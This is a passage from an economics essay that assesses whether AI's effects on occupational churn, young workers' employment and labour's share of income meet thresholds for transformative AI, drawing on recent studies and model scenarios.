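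The 2010s give reason for caution about exposure estimates. Deming and colleagues point out that one of the decade's most cited studies estimated that computers could soon replace nearly half of US employment. The study appeared during one of the most stable periods in the history of American occupations.

Deming and colleagues found more churn from 2010 to 2022 than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly more still from 2010 to 2024, although churn from 2010 to 2019 had been lower than in almost every earlier decade. Comparing periods of twelve and fourteen years with decades makes recent churn look higher. If occupations' shares of employment changed steadily in one direction, fourteen years would produce 40 per cent more churn than ten. Both longer periods also include the pandemic, from which restaurant and personal-care jobs had only partly recovered by 2024. Deming and colleagues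 leave open whether the faster change will last.

They thought it was too early to see any effect of ChatGPT, but they suspected that an older kind of AI had already affected employment. Online retailers have used machine learning since at least the mid-2010s to set prices, recommend products and manage stock. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of US employment between 2013 and 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs. Over the same period, jobs for stockers and order fillers grew by about a million, and the number of light delivery drivers rose by 29 per cent. Online shopping would presumably have grown without machine learning, so it is unclear how much of this shift AI caused. But if it played any part, the 2010s aren't a clean baseline for how occupations change without AI.

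New job titles can also raise the index even if nobody's work has changed. The United States gained four million managers between 2013 and 2023, and Deming and colleagues think some were existing supervisors with a new title.

### The occupational mix since ChatGPT

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how much the US occupational mix has changed since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its index is essentially the reallocation index for occupations. The Lab's first report, in 2025, compared this change with the changes over equally long periods starting in 1984, as computers spread through offices, and in 1996, as the internet spread. The mix had changed slightly faster since ChatGPT's release, by about one percentage point compared with the internet period, but the faster change had begun before the release.

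That report covered 33 months. The researchers wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, they would expect fewer people in the occupations at greatest risk. They found broad stability instead. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a later update described the picture as one of "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level".

The latest update, from 14 October 2026, doesn't change the conclusion. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, and changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival.

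Sampling error pushes an index like this upwards, so small differences in it call for some caution. Suppose two surveys each cover 60,000 workers, spread evenly over a hundred occupations, and nothing changes between them. Chance differences would still produce an index of about 2.3 points, because every random rise or fall counts as movement. With twenty occupations, the figure would be about one point. Comparing periods that used similar surveys removes most of this bias, but a gap of one percentage point could still be partly noise.

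The Lab's result is good evidence against mass displacement by late 2026, but much weaker evidence about changes in tasks within occupations, which the index can't detect. The index also starts in November 2022, a year when most firms did nothing with language models. If large effects began only this year, the index would mix them with three years in which little happened.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

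The strongest evidence that AI has already affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used individual workers' monthly payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to employment in less exposed ones. Employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations stayed stable.

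The estimate accounts for firm-wide shocks, so it doesn't simply reflect troubled companies cutting staff. The result also holds without technology firms, and without jobs that people can do remotely. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work rather than assisting workers. They appeared in the number of jobs rather than in pay.

But the controls can't rule out every other explanation. The data could look much the same if firms everywhere had overhired junior programmers during the pandemic and then stopped. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. This agreement is encouraging, but ChatGPT didn't come out until the end of November 2022, so a decline that started much earlier probably had another cause,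 at least at first.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, groups new graduates by what they studied rather than by the jobs they hold. Initial employment among those with the most exposed degrees was down 5 percentage points, and their earnings were down 13 per cent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This approach includes people who never got into an exposed occupation, whom a payroll study of that occupation can't track.

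Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no such damage in unemployment. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work and AI was more widely used than ever. Recent graduates' unemployment didn't spike compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still didn't increase significantly in 2026.

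The two results can be reconciled. A computer science graduate who ends up managing a shop has left an exposed occupation and probably earns less, but isn't unemployed. Losses concentrated in one group are also hard to see in an average. If a fifth of graduates had highly exposed degrees and unemployment in that group rose by five percentage points, the rate for all graduates would rise by one point, which a household survey could easily miss. Fairlie and Wu's result is still strong evidence against a prediction they quote from the head of the investment company BlackRock, that this year's graduates might face their highest unemployment in years.

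Even a large effect on this group is small relative to the whole economy. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of America's roughly 160 million jobs, and a third of them work in exposed occupations. A 16 per cent fall in their employment in those occupations would be about 700,000 jobs, or 0.4 per cent of the total. The occupational index would change by less than half a point. Because it does not account for age, it would not change if firms replaced junior programmers with senior ones.

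The study's title presents young workers as an early warning of wider effects, which is an extrapolation. It would be right if AI first learned the tasks firms give beginners and then harder ones. If experience stays valuable because someone has to judge AI's output, the effect could stay limited to entry-level jobs. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but they expect that most of the transition is still to come.

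### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 2023 and 2024 to find out who uses AI. The survey covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, teachers and journalists, and they linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Digital Applied (2026) gives the sample as 25,000 employees at 7,000 firms and reports no significant effect on wages or hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than about 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time.

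The Danish study is a more direct test of AI use than the American payroll study, which infers use from people's occupations. The time saving also suggests that task change in Denmark was still small in 2024, far below two-thirds of current work.

The design compares workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with similar workers whose employers didn't. It would miss anything that affected both groups, such as a fall in the price of translation that hurt every translator. People who never got hired aren't in the comparison, so the study doesn't contradict the American finding about entry-level jobs. It covers early chatbots, two years before the AI agents of 2026, in a small country with strong unions. The study shows that adoption can be widespread without changing pay or hours, but gives little guidance on how long that will last.

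### What a record decade would take

Farming and transport together lost 20 points over the thirty years after 1940, or about 6.7 per decade, so the index for the most disrupted American decade must be at least that high. The true record is higher if other groups also shrank, or if the losses were uneven across the three decades. An assumed figure of 10 points allows for both.

| Occupational index over ten years | Net movement in a workforce of 160 million |
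|---|---|
| 6.7 points (minimum for the record) | 11 million |
| 10 points (assumed record) | 16 million |
| 15 points | 24 million |

If the record is 10 points, exceeding it this decade would require a net movement of more than 16 million workers between the twenty broad groups, or 1.6 million a year. A typist who becomes a receptionist wouldn't count, because both jobs belong to the same group.

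Retirement and new entrants could supply that many moves without any layoffs. If people work for about forty years, a quarter of the workforce, or 40 million people, leaves every decade, and a similar number arrive. About 40 per cent of the newcomers would have to enter a different group from the person they replaced.

The limit applies to each occupation separately, though. An occupation that stops hiring entirely shrinks by about 25 per cent in ten years through retirement, so:

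largest fall in share without layoffs or job changes ≈ starting share × 25%

Retirement alone could account for a 10-point shift only if the shrinking occupations started with at least 40 per cent of all jobs. It wouldn't be enough if AI concentrated the same losses in a smaller group. The clerks in the invented economy start with 40 per cent of jobs and lose 25 points, but retirement could account for only 10 of those. The other 15 would have to come from clerks who changed occupation or lost their jobs. Young occupations such as software development would shrink more slowly through retirement than the formula suggests, because few of their workers are near retirement age.

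Past declines mostly stayed close to this limit. According to Deming and colleagues, farming lost 20 to 25 per cent of its employment share each decade between 1880 and 1980, and blue-collar production lost an average of 20 per cent a decade after 1970. Office and administrative support lost 22 per cent between 2012 and 2022. Many people lost their jobs in those years, especially in factories, but on average the declines were slow enough for a change of generations to absorb. A decline of 50 per cent within ten years would be a much clearer break with the past than a high index alone.

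Occupations with young workers can shrink faster than retirement allows if people move on from them quickly. Everyone now aged 22 to 25 will have left that age group in four years, so firms could produce the whole 16 per cent decline in the American payroll data by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the possibility that AI is likewise slowing hiring across the wider economy rather than raising unemployment.

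Adjustment through newcomers is easier on people who already have careers, but it has drawbacks. *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths* (Gaur, 2026) models young workers who learn skills in one occupation that they later need in another, as a programmer might before managing a software team. In the model, automation affects relative wages less in the long run because newcomers choose different first jobs. But automating a junior occupation can also lead to more automation in senior ones, presumably because fewer people learn the skills those jobs require.

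The unemployment rate would be a poor measure of these shifts. Even if all 16 million moves involved a layoff and each person spent three months looking for work, only about 400,000 more people would be unemployed at any given time, raising the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. The rate would rise much further only if people took far longer to find work or if there weren't enough new jobs for them.

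## Income moving from labour to capital

The remaining criterion for transformative AI is a large fall in the labour share, the fraction of an economy's income that goes to workers. This share can fall even if everyone keeps their job.

### How automation lowers the share

In a task-based model, people and machines each earn what buyers spend on the tasks they do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task. Suppose people do tasks that account for 60 per cent of spending, and AI takes over tasks that account for a tenth of that spending. The labour share then falls to 54 per cent and stays there, however cheap the machines become.

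The number of machines starts to matter when the elasticity is lower. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, use a model in which machines can do a fraction b of all tasks and only people can do the rest. With an elasticity of 0.5, and enough machines for all the tasks they can do, it reduces to:

output = 1 ÷ (b² ÷ K + (1 − b)² ÷ L)

labour share = output × (1 − b)² ÷ L

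K is the number of machines and L the number of workers, in units such that one machine does as much as one worker. The starting values below are chosen to give a labour share of 60 per cent:

| | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Labour share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do 50% of tasks | 1.50 | 2.40 | 60% | 1.44 |
| Machines do 55%, before firms build more | 1.50 | 2.47 | 50% | 1.24 |
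| Machines do 55%, after firms build more | 2.24 | 2.96 | 60% | 1.78 |

At first, automating another 5 per cent of tasks raises output by only 3 per cent and cuts pay by 14 per cent. But as firms build more machines, buyers spend more on the remaining human work, which is the bottleneck effect that Aghion, Jones and Jones describe. Once there are 49 per cent more machines, the labour share is back at 60 per cent and pay is 23 per cent above its starting level. A ten-year window could therefore show a fall that later reverses, as may have happened in early industrial Britain, where wages lagged behind output for decades.

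New tasks can also offset automation. Nobody worked as a web developer or data scientist a century ago, and such jobs have replaced some of the work that machines took over. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this can continue indefinitely. People have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and a machine with all of them could do any new human task as soon as someone invented it.

The last offset is a preference for human work. People value a concert partly because humans perform it, even if robots could play just as well. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) gives an example in which people can get only so much enjoyment from machine-made goods. Once those goods are plentiful enough, doubling their supply cuts their price by more than half, so total spending on them falls. The labour share then rises towards 100 per cent, even though machines can do almost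 anything.

Trammell thinks this is possible but unlikely. Land, patented products and other things that people don't make could stay scarce too. Armies and companies in lawsuits may never have enough machine-made goods, because they want more than their rivals have. Time is also limited, so people who spend an evening at a concert give up some better machine-made entertainment. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 per cent of US GDP, and pay in that sector is less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Those figures leave out nurses and teachers, though, whom many people might also prefer to be human.

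### When the share falls towards zero

Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI differently from Karnofsky, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Once the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, the labour share falls towards zero as machines accumulate, as in Nordhaus's model. They put the elasticity at one or less today. The simplest case is perfect substitution:

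output = A × K + B × L

labour share = B × L ÷ (A × K + B × L)

Here A is the productivity of each machine and B is the productivity of each worker. Suppose workers produce 60 per cent of output at the start, and their contribution grows by 2 per cent a year while the machines' contribution grows by 10 per cent. The labour share falls to 41 per cent after ten years, 25 per cent after twenty and 3 per cent after fifty. If the number of workers is constant, pay per worker still grows by 2 per cent a year.

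Scarce land would slow growth but would not protect labour's share of income. Trammell and Korinek put the share going to natural resources below 5 per cent. With resources at 5 per cent, full automation would eventually raise capital's share from 33 to 95 per cent and reduce labour's share to almost zero.

If someone can build a machine that does all human work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying, even if the machine never improves. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect the labour share to collapse at some point. If they are right, a stable labour share today is weak evidence that it will stay stable in the long run.

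They find one exception, in which growth could be rapid with a constant labour share. In this case, machines build other machines without human help, but consumer goods still need both labour and capital, with an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. They set the case aside because it depends on that exact value.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a vanishing labour share requires extreme assumptions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or the return on capital must always exceed depreciation plus the return savers demand for waiting. Otherwise people would stop adding machines before the labour share got near zero. Trammell and Korinek accept a version of the second condition, since machines in their model must be productive enough to reproduce quickly. They and Albrecht seem to disagree mainly about how likely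 that is.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that labour's share of income can fall towards zero even while people still work. In his model, AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and computing power grows without limit. He classes work as a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy, and as supplementary if growth can continue without it, as perhaps with crafts and hospitality. Computers eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, but some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

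The cost of replacing workers with computers limits workers' pay. If the computing power needed to replace a designer could otherwise produce $80,000 of output a year, no firm would pay a designer more than that. Building more data centres keeps output growing but doesn't raise this limit in the long run, so pay levels off.

Restrepo also shows that total pay can't end up lower than it was before AI. If it did, a group of workers could set up a separate economy without AI and earn their old wages. This argument requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce resources. If data centres bid up the price of land and energy, the separate economy would have to pay more for them too. Trammell and Korinek find that wages can fall when land is fixed and machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply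 of land and energy.

Restrepo's result concerns the long run, but it allows a rough estimate of timing. Once computers can do all bottleneck work, the labour share can't exceed human brains' share of total computing power. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain, and report that this capacity has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, it would match the world's roughly 3.3 billion workers in about seven years, which would limit the labour share to 50 per cent. If the brain does a thousand times more computation than they assume, the top of Restrepo's range, reaching that point would take about fifteen years. A shortage of chips therefore doesn't rule out a very large fall in the labour share within a decade, though a lack of adequate software or robots might.

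### A smaller share of a larger economy

Total labour income is the labour share multiplied by output, and average hourly pay is total labour income divided by hours worked. In the invented economy of one hundred workers, hourly pay rose by 19 per cent even though the labour share fell, but most of that rise would have happened without AI. If the labour share would have stayed at 60 per cent without AI, then AI made workers as a group less than 3 per cent better off.

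Labour income stays on its no-AI path if:

output ÷ no-AI output = old labour share ÷ new labour share

The table starts from a labour share of 60 per cent and assumes that output would grow by 2 per cent a year without AI:

| Labour share after ten years | Output must exceed the no-AI path by | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9% | 2.9% a year |
| 50% | 20% | 3.9% a year |
| 45% | 33% | 5.0% a year |
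| 28% | 114% | 10.1% a year |

If AI tripled TFP growth for a decade, output would end up about 42 per cent above its no-AI path, on the earlier assumptions about capital. The labour share could then fall below the earlier 45 per cent, to roughly 42 per cent, without reducing total labour income. This calculation is rough because it holds capital's share fixed.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI automates a large part of cognitive work. By 2030, GDP is 32.4 per cent higher than without AI, but the labour share has fallen from 60 to 45.2 per cent, so total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, quotes their summary of the result: 0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60.

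Alex Tabarrok, an economist, uses this arithmetic to argue that AI would require less redistribution than people fear. In Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), he works out the transfer that would restore total labour income to its no-AI path after ten years, under three views of AI. The last column below follows from his figures:

| View | Growth per person | Labour share | Transfer needed | Labour income without a transfer |
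|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist | 2.1% a year | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | 5% below the no-AI path |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% a year | 51.4% | None | 5% above |
| Technology optimist | 10% a year | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | 19% below |

In the technology optimist's world, the transfer required is only 5.3 per cent of GDP because GDP has become so large. Without the transfer, labour income per person would be about the same as ten years earlier, even though output per person would be 2.6 times as high.

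Tabarrok adds that governments could compensate workers partly by changing which taxes they levy. Federal payroll taxes raise about 6 per cent of US GDP, and a consumption tax could replace them. With a labour share of 45 per cent, he calculates that each dollar moved from labour taxes to consumption taxes would make workers 55 cents better off. This assumes that workers account for 45 per cent of spending. People who live off capital tend to save more, so workers' share of spending would probably be higher than that for some time. If it were 60 per cent, workers would gain only 40 cents for each dollar moved.

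The arithmetic is correct, but the argument sets a low standard. If the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent while output rises by a third, total labour income stays the same and capital income rises by 83 per cent. The argument also depends on rapid growth, as Tabarrok acknowledges. If the labour share fell to 45 per cent without any extra growth, making up the lost labour income would take 15 per cent of GDP every year.

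### Who receives the extra income

How much rising capital income would affect inequality depends on how evenly capital is owned. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The coefficient is zero when everyone has the same amount and one when a single person has everything. The figures come from Trammell and Patel (2025), who expect full automation to make inequality grow indefinitely. Growiec and colleagues attribute the gap between income and wealth inequality to the fact that each person has only one brain, while people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their children.

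Some workers would also lose income even if total labour income did not fall. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive occupations lose income and others gain. Restoring total pay in the cognitive occupations would take about 9 per cent of GDP, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for compensation on that scale after a technological change.

Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic. He expects much of the adjustment to happen as workers retire and new ones enter the workforce, though he concedes that this would help little by 2030. He points out that US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, and that Britain paid slave owners roughly 5 per cent of GDP after abolition. These examples show that governments can find large sums quickly. But the US benefits were a temporary response to the pandemic and the British compensation was a single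 payment, while displaced workers might need support for many years.

AI could also make pay more equal. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which it narrowed productivity differences between workers in coding, customer service and writing, although it widened them in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. Federal Reserve governor Barr's speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026) also raises the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers will benefit most. The labour share would not show these changes in how pay is divided among workers.

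Who receives the extra income also affects government budgets. Dynan and colleagues compare four scenarios over thirty years:

| Who receives the extra income | Workers displaced | GDP gain after 10 and 30 years | Reduction in federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion to income | None | 5% and 16% | 39% of GDP |
| The top fifth, through both pay and capital | None | 5% and 16% | 49% of GDP |
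| The top fifth, through both pay and capital | 2% | 5% and 16% | 49% of GDP |
| Capital owners in the top fifth | 6% | 9% and 35% | 49% of GDP |

The official projection is that federal debt will rise from 101 to 175 per cent of GDP, so even the smallest reduction offsets about half of the increase. Debt falls further when the gains go to the top fifth because those households pay higher tax rates. This improvement may be partly illusory, because it comes largely from letting pensions and public services shrink relative to the economy, which voters might not accept.

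The scenario in which only capital owners gain has about twice the extra growth but no greater reduction in debt, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 per cent on the extra capital income, against 25.9 per cent on the income of the top fifth as a whole. If the same gains went to both the pay and the capital of the top fifth, debt would fall by 94 per cent of GDP instead of 49. The difference supports Korinek and Lockwood's concern in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that labour taxes could raise less revenue just when redistribution is most needed.

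This scenario also nearly follows the break-even line, because all the extra income goes to capital. The labour share would fall from 60 per cent to about 55 per cent after ten years and 44 per cent after thirty. The thirty-year figure would be about 42 per cent if the 6 per cent of workers who are displaced had earned average pay and none of that pay was replaced. Dynan and colleagues say that the labour and capital shares nearly reverse. A test covering a single decade, though, would detect a fall of only about five percentage points.

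### What the figures leave out

Official labour shares differ because statisticians must decide whose income counts as pay and which output to include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share in nonfarm business for the third quarter of 2026 at 52.7 per cent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a Commerce Department figure for the same quarter, calculated by dividing employees' pay and benefits by the income of the whole economy. The Commerce Department measure leaves the earnings of the self-employed out of pay, while the nonfarm business measure includes an estimate of them.

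Housing also affects the comparison, because the national accounts treat homeowners as if they paid rent to themselves and count almost none of that rent as pay. If rents rise, the labour share of the whole economy can fall without any change at work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoids this by excluding owner-occupied housing from business output.

Depreciation may be the most serious problem for measuring AI's effect. Some output only replaces worn-out equipment, so nobody can spend it on anything else. Suppose the original $30 million of capital in the invented economy loses 5 per cent of its value each year, and the additional $12 million is chips that lose 20 per cent.

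| | Year 0 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 million | $13 million |
| Depreciation | $1.5 million | $3.9 million |
| Pay as a share of output | 60% | 55% |
| Pay as a share of output after depreciation | 71% | 79% |

Labour's share of income falls by five points on the usual measure but rises by eight after depreciation is subtracted. Capital owners receive more income before depreciation, but they spend so much of it replacing chips that they have less left than before. A test of redistribution should therefore include both measures, especially during a boom in short-lived equipment.

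Pay in company shares blurs the line between labour and capital income. If an engineer's shares triple in value after the company grants them, the gain doesn't count as pay, even if the engineer took the job hoping for it. A founder's stake is partly a reward for years of work, but little of it is counted as labour income. AI companies pay heavily in shares, so labour income figures may understate what some of their workers receive.

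Income from AI can also fall outside a country's GDP. If a Polish translation agency replaces its staff with an American AI service, the fee is an import and doesn't count towards Polish GDP. Poland's labour share might barely change, even though income that used to go to Polish translators now goes to an American company.

### The American record since 1947

The business series starts in 1947 and peaked at 66.2 per cent in late 1960, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) summarises a November speech by Barr, who said the share was between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54 and 57 per cent.

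Most of the fall therefore came before generative AI. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says that even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). The usual explanations for the falling share include trade, weaker unions, greater market power for large companies and older kinds of automation.

The fall in labour's share of income may also be partly an accounting effect. A speaker in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell, mentions in passing research that finds no fall under consistent accounting rules. One likely reason for the difference is that statisticians now treat software and research as investment rather than as a running cost. This raises measured output and profits but leaves pay unchanged, and the effect is larger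 now because firms spend more on software and research.

The latest labour share, 52.7 per cent, is the lowest in the series. It fell by almost a point over the year because hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation, much less than productivity. So the average worker was earning slightly more per hour when the labour share reached its record low.

Revisions to the labour share can be nearly half as large as a year's change. Indeed Hiring Lab reported a first estimate of 54.1 per cent for the first quarter of 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics later cut to 53.7. The Bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gave a first estimate of 52.8 per cent for the second quarter. That estimate must have been revised upwards, because the November release gave 53.0 per cent for the third quarter as the lowest on record. The December release lowered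 the third-quarter figure to 52.7.

### How large a fall would count

Labour's share fell from its old range of 60 to 65 per cent to 52.7 per cent over 25 years, or about 3 to 5 points per decade. AI would have to cause a considerably faster fall for its effect to stand out. A fall of ten points in ten years, at least twice the earlier pace, seems a reasonable threshold for an exceptional decade, though that number is not derived from economic theory.

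Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which labour's share of income falls by about 15 points by 2030, would easily qualify. The 3.4-point fall that the pessimistic economist expects would be impossible to distinguish from the old trend, and the 5-point fall in Dynan and colleagues' harshest scenario would be difficult to distinguish from it. Tabarrok's optimistic economist expects a fall of 8.6 points, which would not quite qualify, even though workers as a group would be better off than without AI.

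A ten-point fall would take the US labour share to 42.7 per cent. If the share would have stayed at 52.7 per cent without AI, AI would have to raise output by 23 per cent to keep labour income at the level it would otherwise have reached. If the share would have fallen by four points anyway, a 14 per cent increase would be enough. How much of the fall AI caused and whether it made workers poorer therefore both depend on what would have happened without AI.

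Researchers could attribute a fall in the labour share to AI with more confidence if it was largest in the industries and firms where AI had taken over the most work. Productivity should also rise there, which would help distinguish AI from market power, since a company that uses market power to charge more can lower its labour share without becoming more efficient. Growiec and colleagues cite Minniti and others, who find that AI development has lowered the labour share across European regions. Comparisons between industries, firms or regions are better evidence than a national trend, but they can miss income that moves to AI companies elsewhere.

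## Whether the four criteria would be met together

AI can meet some of the criteria without meeting others. If it let every accountant do twice as much work, productivity would rise sharply, and accountants could still earn most of the income from accounting. If it replaced every accountant but cost only slightly less than they did, productivity would hardly change, while nearly all their income would go to the owners of the AI.

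Readers can compare the answers using Korinek and colleagues' model, because it derives most of the relevant indicators from one description of AI. The model does not include industries, so any figure for sectoral reallocation has to be based on its occupations.

### One model of growth, jobs and income

In the model, output comes from many tasks, such as reviewing contracts or taking patients' histories. AI can do part of a task's work, so software might review some contracts while lawyers review the others. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which makes the remaining human work a bottleneck.

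Cognitive occupations employ 62.4 per cent of American workers and cover management, professional, sales and office jobs, including teaching. AI directly affects only the tasks in these occupations, and it affects all others, such as construction, care and driving, indirectly.

Five inputs describe AI, and each scenario sets them for the start of 2030:

| Input | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
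| Reach (m): share of all tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption (d): share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain (a): productivity gain on work done with AI, in log points | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| Automation (ψ): share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks (ρ): new human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

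The productivity gain follows the same task-by-task arithmetic that Acemoglu used:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × m × d × a

In the substantial scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. The proportional change in the labour share is:

change in labour share ≈ −(1 − ρ) × ψ × m × d + ½ × ψ × m × d × a − ⅓ × r

Here r is the rise in the rental price of capital, which is what firms pay to use machines. For the substantial scenario, the three terms are:

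- −6.8 per cent, because machines take over the pay for automated tasks, minus the pay for new ones.
- +2.0 per cent, because buyers spend relatively more on the remaining human work.
- −1.5 per cent, because machines are scarce and their owners can charge more.

The total is about −6 per cent, which lowers the labour share from 60 to roughly 56 per cent. This formula includes terms for automation and new tasks, which the TFP formula does not. AI raises productivity by the same amount whether it assists a worker or works alone, but the worker's pay goes to capital only when AI works alone.

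The supply of capital affects how the gains are divided. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors provide 3 per cent more capital for every 1 per cent rise in its rental price. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 per cent above its no-AI path, which helps explain why GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP. If investors provided only 1 per cent more, the average wage would be 9 per cent below its no-AI path instead of 10 per cent above it.

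Displaced workers also need time to find new jobs. In normal times, about one in seven people who find work moves between the two groups. To match this, the model makes a search outside one's own group 17 per cent as effective as a search within it. That figure falls to 8 per cent in the substantial scenario and 4 per cent in the extreme one, on the assumption that moving is harder when many people try it at once. Wages for cognitive work also fall slowly, so firms lay people off instead of keeping them on at lower pay.

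### The three scenarios in 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the no-AI path | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
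| Other wages, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Even the substantial scenario would be a remarkable boom. Its 5.4 per cent growth exceeds the 4.7 per cent that the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com years. But it meets none of the published thresholds:

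| Published threshold | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth at least three times normal (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | No (1.2 times) | No (2.3 times) | Yes (7.3 times) |
| Output growth of at least 20% a year (Cotra, Nordhaus) | No | No | No |
| Output growth above 30% a year (Davidson) | No | No | No |
| AI can do the work behind over half of wages (Karnofsky) | No (20%) | No (30%) | Not quite (50%) |
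| AI can do 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs (Khosla) | No | No | No |

The extreme scenario easily passes the TFP test but reaches only half of Davidson's 30 per cent. It would probably meet the threshold in MacAskill's bet with Moll, 15 per cent per person, though narrowly. The scenario's 15.4 per cent is a logarithmic change, equivalent to ordinary growth of about 16.6 per cent.

The row for Karnofsky's criterion makes it look easier for AI to meet than it is, because the 50 per cent figure includes tasks where AI only assists and covers only the United States. No scenario could meet Khosla's criterion, because cognitive occupations make up less than 80 per cent of jobs.

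The other three criteria have no published thresholds, but the historical benchmarks suggested earlier can be used instead. The extreme scenario passes the ten-point benchmark for the labour share whatever the supply of capital. Even with unlimited capital at an unchanged price, the share falls to 49 per cent.

The occupational result is less certain. Cognitive jobs fall from 62.4 to about 53.5 per cent of employment, so the reallocation index for the two groups is about 9 points. The assumed record for a whole decade is 10 points, but it is measured with a finer list of occupations, which would tend to raise the figure. The extreme scenario would therefore probably exceed that record well before its ten years ended.

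But if cognitive wages could fall freely, cognitive employment would drop by only 1.3 per cent, because workers would stay in their occupations at much lower pay. Cognitive wages would be 42 per cent below their no-AI path, while GDP would still be 37 per cent above its no-AI path. The occupational index would be little more than one point, so a test based on employment could miss the large fall in wages.

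Sectoral reallocation looks smaller still. Suppose 40 per cent of jobs are in industries where nine out of ten workers have cognitive occupations, and each kind of job grows or shrinks at the same rate in every industry. Those industries' share of employment would fall from 40 to about 36 per cent, which gives an index of 4 points. Dividing the industries more finely couldn't raise the index above 9 points on that assumption, because most industries employ both kinds of worker, so it would still fall short of the 15-point benchmark.

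So by 2030 the most disruptive scenario would qualify as transformative under a rule that requires any one of the criteria, but not under a rule that requires all four. If the ten years began in 2026, the remaining criteria could be met as late as 2036.

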